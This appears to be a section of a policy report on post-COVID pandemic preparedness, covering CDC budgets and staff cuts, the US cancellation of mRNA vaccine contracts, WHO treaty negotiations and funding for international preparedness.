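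A less visible effect of the lapse is uncertainty for suppliers. Companies that make smallpox vaccine or anthrax drugs have few customers besides governments, so they need some assurance that the government will still be buying in ten years. On November 24, 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Neal Dunn introduced a new renewal bill. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists this uncertainty among the reasons for the bill. Three years after the lapse, Congress had still not passed a full renewal, although one had followed each of H1N1, Ebola and Zika, and COVID-19 was far worse than any of them. The PREVENT Pandemics Act did some of what a full renewal would have done, which probably made one less urgent.

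### Emergency money and the attempt to recover it

The CDC received $25.2 billion directly from the COVID-19 laws and administered more than $40 billion in grants from other health accounts. It had received $1.77 billion for the 2014 Ebola outbreak and $394 million for Zika. Most of the COVID-19 money paid for the response, but some went to general capacity. The largest such programme is a grant of about $5 billion over five years, which 107 state and local health departments use to hire staff and replace old data systems. Most of the grant is one-time money, so many of the people it pays may lose their jobs when it ends on November 30, 2027.

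The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics survived its first budget cycles on regular funding, but it was smaller than its founders had planned. The CDC set it up in 2021 with emergency funds to predict how outbreaks would spread, and it built a network of more than 100 partners to help local health departments do the same. Trust for America's Health reports that the centre received $50 million in regular funding in fiscal 2023 and $41 million in 2024, while experts thought it needed $100 million a year to continue at its existing level. The wider budget line that pays for it fell from $938 million to $913 million in fiscal 2026.

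Congress began taking back emergency money well before the second Trump administration. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, a deal between Biden and House Republicans to raise the debt limit, cancelled about $13.2 billion in unspent pandemic funds across the health agencies. The cuts included about $430 million for tracking how diseases emerge and change, and nearly $18 million for data and forecasting.

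In late March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, went much further and announced that it would recover about $11.4 billion in COVID-era grants administered by the CDC, and another $1 billion for mental health and addiction services. The administration argued that the emergency Congress had funded was over, and that spending more of the money two years after the federal declaration ended would be wasteful. The argument is strong for money meant for COVID-19 testing sites or vaccination drives. The states also knew that the grants were temporary, and nobody had promised to replace them.

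The argument is weaker for the largest part of the money, about $8.9 billion in a programme for disease surveillance and laboratories, which health departments also use against measles and influenza. Congress had intended some of the pandemic money for general public health capacity from the start. In 2023 it reviewed the unspent funds and cancelled only some of them, which suggests that it wanted agencies to spend the rest.

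States sued, and courts blocked the terminations in those states and the District of Columbia. The cases were still unresolved at the end of 2025, according to McKillop and colleagues. For much of that year, a health department's ability to keep its grant could therefore depend on whether its state had joined a lawsuit. By May 13, 2026, HHS had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. That count covers terminations for any reason since January 2025, so it does not measure how much of the $11.4 billion the government recovered.

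Disputes continued in February 2026, when the government moved to suspend about $600 million in public health grants to four states before a court temporarily stopped it, according to Crowley's *Public health needs steady budgets*. Crowley argues that such episodes do harm even when the money comes back. A health department that does not know whether it can pay an epidemiologist next month may have to let that person go. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, says in Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) that local health leaders no longer assume that money in a federal budget will stay there.

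### Budgets proposed and budgets enacted

Many reports of enormous cuts to the CDC describe what President Trump proposed. He requested $4.32 billion for the agency for fiscal 2026, less than half the $9.17 billion it had the year before, according to ASPPH's *Fiscal Year 2027 Funding Priorities*. He also proposed closing the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals plan together for disasters. The White House called it wasteful, according to Healthbeat (2025). Closing it also fitted an executive order that shifts responsibility for preparedness to the states, including for their own supplies of protective equipment.

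Congress rejected nearly all of this. The law that Trump signed on February 3, 2026, gave the CDC $9.15 billion and slightly increased the hospital programme. Congress also tried to stop the administration from getting the same result by other means. For the first time, the law itself bound the CDC to the amounts Congress listed for each of its more than 160 programmes. It also required HHS to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, and to publish a detailed plan 60 days before moving any CDC programme elsewhere in the department. Congress defended preparedness against a president whose own party controlled both chambers, even though politicians may gain few votes from it, as Healy and Malhotra found. One likely reason is that about 80% of the CDC's domestic budget has gone to states, localities and other partners outside the agency, so cuts would have affected every member's district.

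For fiscal 2027 the president requested $5.48 billion, and Congress had not yet decided the final amount when Trust for America's Health reviewed the proposal in September 2026. The request is 41% below the fiscal 2026 level if programmes that would move to a new agency count as cuts, and 18% below if those programmes are left out of the comparison. Trust for America's Health counted the funding those programmes would receive at the new agency and found a total reduction of 31%, or $2.86 billion. This is the most useful figure because many of the programmes would shrink or close when they moved.

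### Money without staff

The CDC lost staff even though the budget stayed level. By May 2026 it had about 3,600 fewer employees than at the end of fiscal 2024, a fall of 28%, according to Trust for America's Health. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* found a fall of 26.7% by February 2026. HHS carried out some of the layoffs so hastily that it had to reverse them. In October 2025, for instance, it sent dismissal notices to about 1,300 CDC employees and withdrew roughly 700 of the notices within days.

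McKillop and colleagues report that some of those who left were specialists whose laboratories had no equivalent elsewhere in the country. Many others worked on subjects that seem unrelated to pandemics, but the CDC depends on such people in an emergency. When Zika arrived in 2016, experts on birth defects and maternal health joined experts on mosquito-borne disease in the response, because the virus harmed babies in the womb.

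The loss of staff also affects how the money is spent. A budget table would show no change in the hospital programme, but most of its 2025 funds, due to reach states in July, did not arrive until late September.

### How much is left compared with 2019

In real terms, the CDC's post-pandemic budget increase had disappeared by 2026, even though Congress never made a large cut. Trust for America's Health calculates that the budget, in 2024 dollars, rose from $8.71 billion in fiscal 2019 to $9.40 billion in 2023, then fell to $9.17 billion in 2024. If prices have risen by 2.5 to 3% a year since then, the $9.15 billion that Congress enacted for 2026 is worth between $8.6 and $8.7 billion. The 2019 budget was itself slightly smaller than the 2015 budget.

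Two grant programmes are a closer measure of preparedness. The CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants pay all or part of the wages of nearly 6,000 state and local preparedness workers. A separate budget line for hospitals funds the Hospital Preparedness Program and some related networks. The government built up both after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001.

| Fiscal year | State grants ($ million) | In 2024 dollars | Hospital line ($ million) | In 2024 dollars |
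|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | not comparable | not comparable | 515 | about 850 |
| 2019 | 675 | about 810 | 265 | about 320 |
| 2024 | 735 | 735 | 305 | 305 |
| 2026 | 735 | about 695 | 307 | about 290 |

The 2019 conversions assume that prices rose by about a fifth between 2019 and 2024, and the 2026 conversions assume the same recent inflation as above. There is no comparable 2003 figure for the state grants because the CDC later changed how it reported them. The CDC's total spending on emergency preparedness programmes, a broader measure, fell by about half after inflation between fiscal 2002 and 2022, according to a press release on PR Newswire.

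Both programmes get more dollars than before COVID-19, but after inflation their combined budget in 2026 was about an eighth smaller than in 2019. The pandemic only briefly slowed a decline that had already lasted more than 15 years. The hospital programme's budget now buys about a third of what it did in 2003.

Funding is an imperfect guide to what states can do. HHS awards almost $900 million a year through the two programmes, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the department does not adequately track whether states and localities could respond effectively to an emergency (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination*, 2026).

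A few things are better than in 2019. The reserve fund that lets the CDC respond to an outbreak without waiting for a new law was new then, and Congress had put in $50 million. In March 2026 it held $541 million, mainly because Congress added $600 million in the first weeks of the pandemic. An older fund for public health emergencies of all kinds held only $56,508. The forecasting centre and OPPR were both created after 2019, though OPPR now has a staff of one. Many health departments also have newer data systems and extra workers until the infrastructure grant ends in 2027.

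The United States passed the adoption stage of the five-stage test and mostly failed the funding stage. Survival is harder to judge, because the new bodies still exist but do much less than Congress intended. The CDC's workforce grew during the pandemic, so it has probably shrunk by less than 28% since 2019. But with its 2019 budget, fewer experienced people and unreliable grants, the agency is unlikely to be better prepared than it was then. Overall, federal preparedness was probably somewhat weaker in late 2026 than just before COVID-19, with the reserve fund as the clearest exception.

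## Why did the United States cut mRNA and other vaccine programmes?

Congress protected most of the CDC's budget in 2026, but not federal vaccine development. In 2025 HHS ended or rejected mRNA vaccine projects worth more than $1.2 billion. mRNA vaccines were probably the greatest success of the COVID-19 response, so past failure does not easily explain the cuts.

### What mRNA vaccines did in the pandemic

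An mRNA vaccine contains a strand of genetic code, wrapped in a bubble of fat, that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. The immune system learns to recognise that piece and attacks the real virus if it appears later. Developers can target a new virus by changing little besides the code, which is why people call the technology a platform. According to CEPI (2025), the vaccine coalition founded after Ebola, developers can design an mRNA vaccine within days of seeing a virus's genetic sequence. Manufacturers of conventional influenza vaccines have to grow the virus in eggs or cells, which can take months.

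Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. The first trial volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. Trials took up most of those eleven months, and designing a vaccine faster does not shorten them. Influenza is a partial exception, because regulators generally let manufacturers change the strain in a licensed flu vaccine without repeating the large trials. Licensing an mRNA vaccine against one pandemic flu strain could therefore reduce the time needed to authorise a vaccine against another.

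Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved vary widely. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives between December 2020 and December 2021. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to reported deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. Fitting the model to excess deaths instead raised the estimate to 19.8 million. Both estimates assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many people would probably have taken more precautions as deaths mounted, so both estimates are likely too high.

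*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower central estimate for a longer period, 2.5 million deaths averted (range 1.4 to 4.0 million), according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis argues that earlier work overestimated how well the vaccines worked, did not account enough for how quickly protection waned, and used less credible estimates of how often infection kills.

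The estimates are too far apart to settle the disagreement by averaging them. A Yale-led study estimated that the vaccines prevented more than 3 million deaths in two years in the United States alone, which is more than Ioannidis and colleagues' total for the whole world. The global estimates also cover every type of COVID-19 vaccine, so they do not show what mRNA vaccines achieved alone. But most vaccinated Americans received mRNA vaccines, and even the low estimate implies a very large benefit.

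### What the government cancelled

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency created by the 2006 preparedness law, is the main federal funder of such work. It pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests that have few buyers until an emergency. In 2023 the Biden administration started Project NextGen, a roughly $5 billion programme to improve on the first COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The project funded nasal and oral vaccines that might block infection, vaccines that might protect for longer or against new variants, and vaccines against many coronaviruses at once.

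Opposition to mRNA cannot by itself explain the cuts, because they also affected vaccines that did not use it. The cuts reached much of Project NextGen. Absolutely Maybe's *Another Intranasal Covid Vaccine Starting in the US*, a spring 2026 review of the field, found that the government had terminated funding for a trial by GeoVax. The company's vaccine was for people with weak immune systems and used a modified virus rather than mRNA. The government also stopped recruitment for a large trial of Vaxart's oral vaccine, though researchers would finish following the roughly 5,000 people who had already taken it. Two other trials were apparently not going ahead as planned. Some work continued, including a trial by Capricor and government trials of nasal vaccines.

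On May 28, 2025, HHS cancelled Moderna's contract for vaccines against influenza strains that could cause a pandemic. CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* reports awards of $176 million from July 2024 and $590 million from January 2025, a total of $766 million. The main candidate targeted H5 bird flu, which had recently spread to American cattle. On the day of the cancellation, Moderna reported encouraging early results from a trial in about 300 adults.

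The contract gave HHS the right to buy doses before a pandemic. HHS could also quickly redirect money to mRNA vaccines against other strains or diseases, according to CIDRAP's *HHS awards Moderna $176 million to develop mRNA H5 avian flu vaccine*. The government could therefore start work on a new threat without first negotiating a new contract.

On August 5, HHS announced that BARDA would end 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. The announcement combined several kinds of decision, although news reports often described it as $500 million of cancelled research. HHS terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from other contracts, and rejected or cancelled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. One of the companies, Gritstone, had already gone bankrupt and sold its assets in January. HHS allowed a few late-stage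 contracts to finish, including one with Arcturus, and said that other uses of mRNA in the department would continue.

HHS could make these cuts without a vote in Congress. That made BARDA's contracts easier to end than the CDC's grants, which had defenders in every state.

The record in 2026 was more mixed. The FDA at first refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, arguing that the trial should have compared it with the high-dose vaccine recommended for older people. After an outcry from infectious disease experts, the agency reversed its decision within a week. In August it approved the vaccine, mFlusiva, for adults aged 50 and over, according to CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*. The approval for people over 65 is provisional, pending further evidence. A federal court also blocked some of the administration's changes to vaccine policy, according to BioPharma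 Dive's *Vaccine development*, but HHS does not appear to have restored the cancelled BARDA projects.

BARDA also kept preparing for pandemics. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a competition for drugs that would each work against a family of viruses, such as the one that includes dengue and Zika. BARDA increased the competition's funding from $100 million to $150 million in August 2026. The familiar cycle of panic and neglect therefore explains only part of what happened. When reporters asked President Trump about the August 2025 cuts, he praised the first-term programme that had sped up COVID-19 vaccines but added that it was "now a long time ago". But his officials gave specific objections to mRNA.

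### Do mRNA vaccines fail against respiratory viruses?

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, said BARDA was ending the projects because mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He also said a single mutation could make such a vaccine ineffective.

Kennedy has a point about infection. The original trials found the vaccines more than 90% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but protection against infection and mild illness waned, and new variants reduced it further. Protection against severe illness lasted better. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr. Justifies Cuts to mRNA Vaccine Projects With Falsehoods* (2025) cites a March 2022 CDC study in which two or three doses cut the risk of death or mechanical ventilation by 90%. CDC data on the 2024–2025 vaccines showed about 45% fewer hospitalisations among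 people aged 65 and over without weakened immune systems. That figure is lower partly because most people in the comparison already had some immunity from earlier infections or doses.

Few vaccines would qualify for funding if they had to prevent infection. Conventional flu vaccines are typically less than 50% effective at preventing infection, yet they still reduce severe illness. Kennedy's claim is also hard to reconcile with the approval of mFlusiva by the FDA, which is part of the department he runs.

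The claim about mutations is weaker still. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, told FactCheck.org that it was "flat out wrong". Variants needed many mutations to reduce the vaccines' effectiveness, and the vaccines still gave some protection against severe disease. The problem isn't specific to mRNA either, since Novavax's protein-based COVID-19 vaccine also targets only one part of the virus. Manufacturers can update mRNA vaccines faster than conventional ones, which is an advantage against a rapidly mutating virus.

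Kennedy also said vaccination encourages new mutations and can prolong a pandemic. Mutations arise at random, and Full Fact's *Robert F Kennedy Jr wrong about mRNA vaccines’ effectiveness* points out that there is no known way for a vaccine to make them more likely. Immunity can favour variants that partly escape it, but this applies to immunity from infection as well as from vaccination, and several major variants became dominant before vaccines were available.

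### Were the vaccines unsafe or poorly tested?

When HHS cancelled the Moderna contract, its spokesman called mRNA technology "under-tested" and accused the previous administration of hiding "legitimate safety concerns from the public". *HHS Misleads on mRNA Vaccine Safety After Pulling Moderna Funding*, another FactCheck.org article, sets out the evidence on both claims.

The trials before authorisation included tens of thousands of people, and Americans have since received hundreds of millions of doses under several monitoring systems. Those systems detected a rare side effect, an inflammation of the heart called myocarditis, mainly in teenage boys and young men after a second dose. Most cases were mild, and myocarditis caused by COVID-19 itself tends to be more severe. Data presented to the CDC's vaccine advisers in April 2025 showed no significant link between the vaccines and myocarditis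 over the previous three years.

The accusation of concealment rests mostly on events in May 2021. CDC officials drafted an urgent alert to doctors about myocarditis, decided not to send it, and posted guidance on the agency's website instead. In a report, a Senate subcommittee treated this as evidence that they had played down the risk. But newspapers were already covering the possible link, partly using information from the CDC, and in June a CDC working group called an association likely. Jesse Goodman, a former chief scientist of the FDA, thinks it is fair to ask whether officials could have communicated better or faster, but has seen no convincing evidence that anyone kept the risk secret.

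Goodman also argues that cutting research is a strange response to a shortage of testing. The CDC had recently cancelled funding for COVID-19 vaccine safety work at the Global Vaccine Data Network, an international research group, which makes the government's stated concern harder to believe. A plan from October 2026 fits that concern better. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Better monitoring could answer some remaining safety questions, but the government could have introduced it without ending the development contracts.

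### Is public distrust a reason to stop?

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, gave a different reason in an August 2025 *Washington Post* column, arguing that the mRNA platform had "failed a crucial test: earning public trust" (quoted in *The Bad-Faith “Rationale” for Halting NIH Support for mRNA Vaccine Research*). He had earlier blamed the distrust on pressure to get vaccinated and the many infections among vaccinated people.

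This argument is harder to dismiss because it could hold even if the vaccines are safe and effective. A vaccine doesn't protect people who refuse it, so a government planning for an emergency should consider how many will accept it. Doubts about mRNA may also matter commercially. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) lists scepticism among the factors that could limit the impact of Moderna's new flu vaccine.

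But public opinion had not turned against mRNA vaccines as decisively as Bhattacharya suggested. A May 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, found that 16% of Americans did not trust them, while 52% wanted more information, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *NIH Is Sowing “mRNA Distrust”*. Ferric Fang, a microbiologist at the University of Washington, saw the poll as a reason to inform people rather than to end research. People might also judge the risks differently in a deadlier pandemic.

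The argument has a further problem, which is that officials helped create the distrust they cited. Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* notes that some of it came from Kennedy's own misleading statements. If distrust is enough to justify ending a programme, opponents can defeat a vaccine that works by persuading people that it doesn't. (A later section examines where the wider distrust came from.)

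### The whole-virus alternative

The administration also said it had a better alternative to fund. In May 2025, HHS (2025) announced Generation Gold Standard, an NIH programme to develop vaccines that would each work against many influenza viruses or coronaviruses. Scientists inactivate a whole virus with the chemical beta-propiolactone, which stops it from causing infection but preserves its structure. The immune system is then exposed to many parts of the virus instead of one, which might broaden protection. HHS planned to start trials of universal flu vaccines in 2026 and aimed for FDA approval in 2029. HealthDay, citing CBS News, reported that HHS had transferred $500 million to the programme from money set aside for other research.

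Doctors have used inactivated vaccines for decades, and the NIH began testing one of the programme's candidates in people before the second Trump administration, so the idea is not fringe. NIAID's *Trial of Potential Universal Flu Vaccine Opens at NIH Clinical Center* describes a safety trial for up to 100 adults, which Anthony Fauci, then the institute's director, welcomed. A universal vaccine would also weaken the case for mRNA. If governments could stockpile a vaccine that worked against the next pandemic virus, they would have much less need to design a new one quickly.

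Nobody has shown that this vaccine can do that. Michael Osterholm, director of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, said that earlier research had not found the technology effective. Vaccines made from whole pathogens can also cause more side effects than the alternatives, although Kennedy called the new platforms safer. Hotez described China's whole-virus COVID-19 vaccine as "pretty mediocre" and warned that growing large amounts of virus would probably take too long in a new pandemic. HHS also presented government ownership as a protection against commercial conflicts of interest, but some scientists developing the platform held senior positions at the NIH.

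Funding both approaches would have been sensible, because a universal vaccine might fail and mRNA had already worked once. HHS instead moved money from mRNA to universal vaccines, years before anyone could know whether they would work.

### Who took over, and what is gone

Development of Moderna's H5 vaccine continued after CEPI agreed in December 2025 to provide up to $54.3 million for a final-stage trial in the United Kingdom and the United States, the first such trial of an mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu. In return, Moderna promised that in a flu pandemic it would reserve 20% of the vaccine's production capacity to supply low- and middle-income countries at affordable prices. The trial has since begun, according to Gavi's *How a rapid-response bird flu vaccine trial is shaping global preparedness*. HHS had expected it to start as early as 2025 and CEPI planned it for early 2026, so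 the cancellation may have delayed this vaccine by only about a year.

CEPI's money is about 7% of what HHS had promised. It pays for a trial but does not restore the American government's right to buy doses or its option to move quickly to another virus.

Other projects have been less successful. GeoVax was still looking for partners in spring 2026. Vaxart had found a manufacturer, but the deal depended on good trial results. Absolutely Maybe also describes strong support for mRNA elsewhere, particularly in Japan, where the government has helped VLP Therapeutics develop vaccines that make more copies of their own mRNA inside the body. More than 10,000 people have joined its late-stage trials. A similar vaccine from the American company Arcturus is authorised in Japan, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The American cuts do not explain this activity, because the Japanese trials began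 in 2021 and Japan authorised the Arcturus vaccine in 2023.

Drew Weissman, who shared a Nobel Prize for the research behind mRNA vaccines, said the administration was "killing the technology in the United States". His warning looks too strong for commercial vaccines but is more plausible for early research. Moderna has four approved mRNA products in the country, and a seasonal flu vaccine could help keep factories and skilled staff busy between pandemics. Most academic projects, however, start with government money, and young scientists may go wherever they can find funding. Any damage to early research would take years to show.

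The United States can therefore still make mRNA vaccines, but it has given up much of its ability to direct that work towards pandemics. The loss matters most for vaccines that have no commercial market until the virus starts to spread, because companies have little reason to work on them in advance at their own expense.

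## Did other countries and international bodies do better?

Other governments have done better than Congress at passing reforms, though not much better at paying for them. Since 2024 they have revised the main treaty on outbreaks, adopted a second one and opened several new public health agencies. But many of them, like the United States, let preparedness shrink after the emergency, though the United States was unusual in also turning against a vaccine technology that had just worked.

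### A treaty that no country can sign yet

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. WHO calls it legally binding, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Those countries would have to write national pandemic plans, watch for diseases spreading from animals to people, protect health workers and strengthen the regulators that approve vaccines. They would also need policies on attaching conditions to public research money, so that the resulting vaccines reach poorer countries.

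Many of these duties are soft, since phrases such as "as appropriate" let governments decide how far to go, and companies share technology only on terms they have accepted. The Agreement contains no budget and no penalties. Negotiators also specified that WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, because opponents had claimed that the treaty would give it those powers.

The firmest commitment is an exchange in which countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and the manufacturers that use them would share some of what they make. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they produced them, with at least half of that donated. Countries have had little reason to share quickly without such a deal. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant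 in November 2021, other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa.

The Agreement leaves the working details of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until they finish the annex (WHO, 2026), and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. Negotiators missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and got another year.

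WHO member states still disagree about basic points. In September they were discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own sharing system (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the start of that round wanted binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

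The main difficulty is that genetic sequences are easy to copy. If companies can download one from a public database, they have little reason to sign a contract to get it. African countries have therefore proposed that countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. In response to the view that companies will get the sequences anyway, Pakistan said that finding data somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Tight control would give poorer countries more bargaining power, but it could slow the research that everyone needs in the first weeks of an outbreak.

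The ninth round of talks ended in November 2026 without an annex. Member states reaffirmed that they would finish it for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). WHO's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, took about 18 months to get the 40 ratifications it needed to take effect. At a similar pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect around the end of 2028 at the earliest, nine years after the first COVID-19 cases.

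### Rules that took effect by default

The amended International Health Regulations have got further than the Pandemic Agreement. Governments adopted the amendments in June 2024, and the changes took effect on September 19, 2025. The Regulations already covered 196 countries, as WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) notes. Amendments to them apply to every member that does not object in time, whereas countries must act to join the Pandemic Agreement. A UK Parliament statement explains that governments had ten months from WHO's formal notice to reject the changes or register reservations. The United Kingdom accepted all of them.

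The best-known change is a new category of "pandemic emergency" for the most serious global threats. In January 2020 WHO could declare only an international health emergency, and when its director-general called COVID-19 a pandemic six weeks later, the word had no legal effect under the Regulations. The amendments also improve the detection of threats and access to financing and medical countermeasures, according to The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026). (Former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led the panel, which reviewed the COVID-19 response for WHO.) The amendments give WHO no new powers. South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, thinks the real challenge is building the capacity to carry them out. Most countries were slow to build that capacity under the 2005 Regulations.

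The United States began the process that led to the amendments under President Biden (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). The Trump administration formally rejected the amendments in July 2025 (New India Abroad, 2025). Italy and Israel also rejected them. These rejections weaken the system, but the amendments still apply in most of the world, and a new American government could accept them later.

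### Who pays for poorer countries to prepare?

In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that low- and middle-income countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. That November, the G20 group of large economies set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help close the gap. By June 2026, 28 governments and other donors had pledged nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). That is roughly $800 million a year, or about 8% of the gap.

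The fund prefers to cite a larger number, a portfolio of $11.5 billion covering 67 projects in 128 countries. Only $1.4 billion of this is its own grants. Another $6.1 billion comes from international partners and $4.0 billion from the countries' own budgets, so the fund reports that each dollar of grants has brought in seven more. Some governments and development banks would surely have spent part of that money anyway, and nobody knows how much. The true effect of the grants is therefore between $1.4 billion and $11.5 billion, probably well below the top of that range.

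Some evidence suggests that the money helps. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) covers 31 outbreaks that projects tracked against the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day and complete the first response within seven more. Countries met the target in 52% of these outbreaks, up from 14% in the previous report. But the projects supplied the data themselves, and the earlier figure came from far fewer outbreaks. Grant applications have totalled more than six times the available money, so a lack of willing countries does not explain the slow progress.

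Donors pay for the Pandemic Fund. In July 2024 the fund had raised about $2 billion and was seeking at least $2 billion more. Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024) reported pledges of $667 million from the United States and $54 million from Germany. Two years later the fund's total was nearly $3 billion, so it had raised only about half of the new money it sought. The American pledge equals more than a fifth of that total.

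European governments have also cut aid, and American politics doesn't fully explain why. In February 2025 the United Kingdom announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Such cuts have affected the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and supports many of the laboratories and health workers needed in an outbreak. It sought $18 billion for 2026 to 2028. Its early count put pledges at about $11.9 billion, and it remained more than $5 billion short even with record private donations, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*.

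Only some donors made cuts. Donor Tracker found that, of seven donors that pledged early, Germany and the United Kingdom gave less than in the previous round, Denmark and Spain gave more, and Switzerland, Australia and Norway gave about the same. The governments that cut funding had other priorities, but had not turned against public health as some American officials had. Their cuts are closer to the ordinary neglect that Downs and the 2017 working group described.

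### WHO without its largest donor

Although COVID-19 gave governments a reason to strengthen WHO, the United States completed its withdrawal on January 22, 2026. The official statement, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), gives WHO's handling of COVID-19 as the first reason. It accuses WHO of declaring an emergency too late, praising China despite signs that China was hiding information, and being slow to acknowledge airborne spread. Many scientists share the last criticism. It also says WHO adopted no meaningful reforms afterwards, although the United States itself started the revision of the Regulations and then rejected it.

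It is legally unclear whether the United States and Argentina have left the World Health Organization (WHO). The United States withdrew without paying $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and WHO does not consider the withdrawal complete until the country pays, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly declined to recognise Argentina's withdrawal and left the country's status unresolved, according to *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

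The financial effects are clearer. WHO planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, excluding polio work and emergency appeals, but its members approved $4.2 billion. That is around 15% less than the previous two-year budget of about $5 billion. The 21% cut usually reported is measured against the plan. The new budget is nearly a quarter larger in cash than the $3.4 billion base budget for 2018–19 but roughly the same after inflation, so WHO, like the CDC, is about where it was before the pandemic, at least on paper.

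In practice, WHO may be worse off. In May 2026 it was still $420 million short of its reduced base budget and another $553 million short for its separate emergency operations, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The contingency fund that pays for the first days of an outbreak response held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. WHO expected to have lost nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. The committee that oversees its emergency work warned that WHO was repeating a mistake from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when it cut its outbreak teams.

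The cuts were somewhat less severe in Africa. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reports that its base budget fell 14%, from $1.326 billion to $1.139 billion. But many African countries lost American and European aid at the same time.

One post-pandemic reform that has held up fairly well is the increase in WHO's compulsory dues. WHO depends mostly on voluntary donations, which donors usually reserve for particular projects. According to WHO, dues covered only 16% of its approved budget in 2020–21. In 2022 members agreed to raise them in steps until they cover half the base budget by 2030–31, and in May 2025 they approved another increase even as the American withdrawal forced them to shrink the budget. But Think Global Health reports that $184 million in dues was outstanding for 2025. The United States owed three-quarters of it, and 46 other members had also failed to pay within the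 year.

### New agencies in Europe, Asia and Africa

Several governments built or reorganised agencies after the pandemic, with varying legal protection and funding.

| Body | Legal basis | Regular money | Main test since COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) | A European Commission decision of 2021, with no founding statute | Shares of EU programmes, about €6 billion planned for 2022–2027 | Bought mpox vaccine within weeks in 2022 |
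| UK Health Security Agency | Part of the health department, with no statute of its own | Part of the health department's budget | Mpox in 2022 and a national exercise in 2025 |
| Australian Centre for Disease Control | An Act of 2025; independent since January 2026 | About A$250 million over four years | Too new for a major one |
| Japan Institute for Health Security | A law of 2023; opened in April 2025 | State grants and hospital income | Too new for a major one |
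| Africa CDC | An African Union statute; more autonomy since 2022 | Member contributions and large foreign donations | Mpox from 2024 and Ebola in 2026 |

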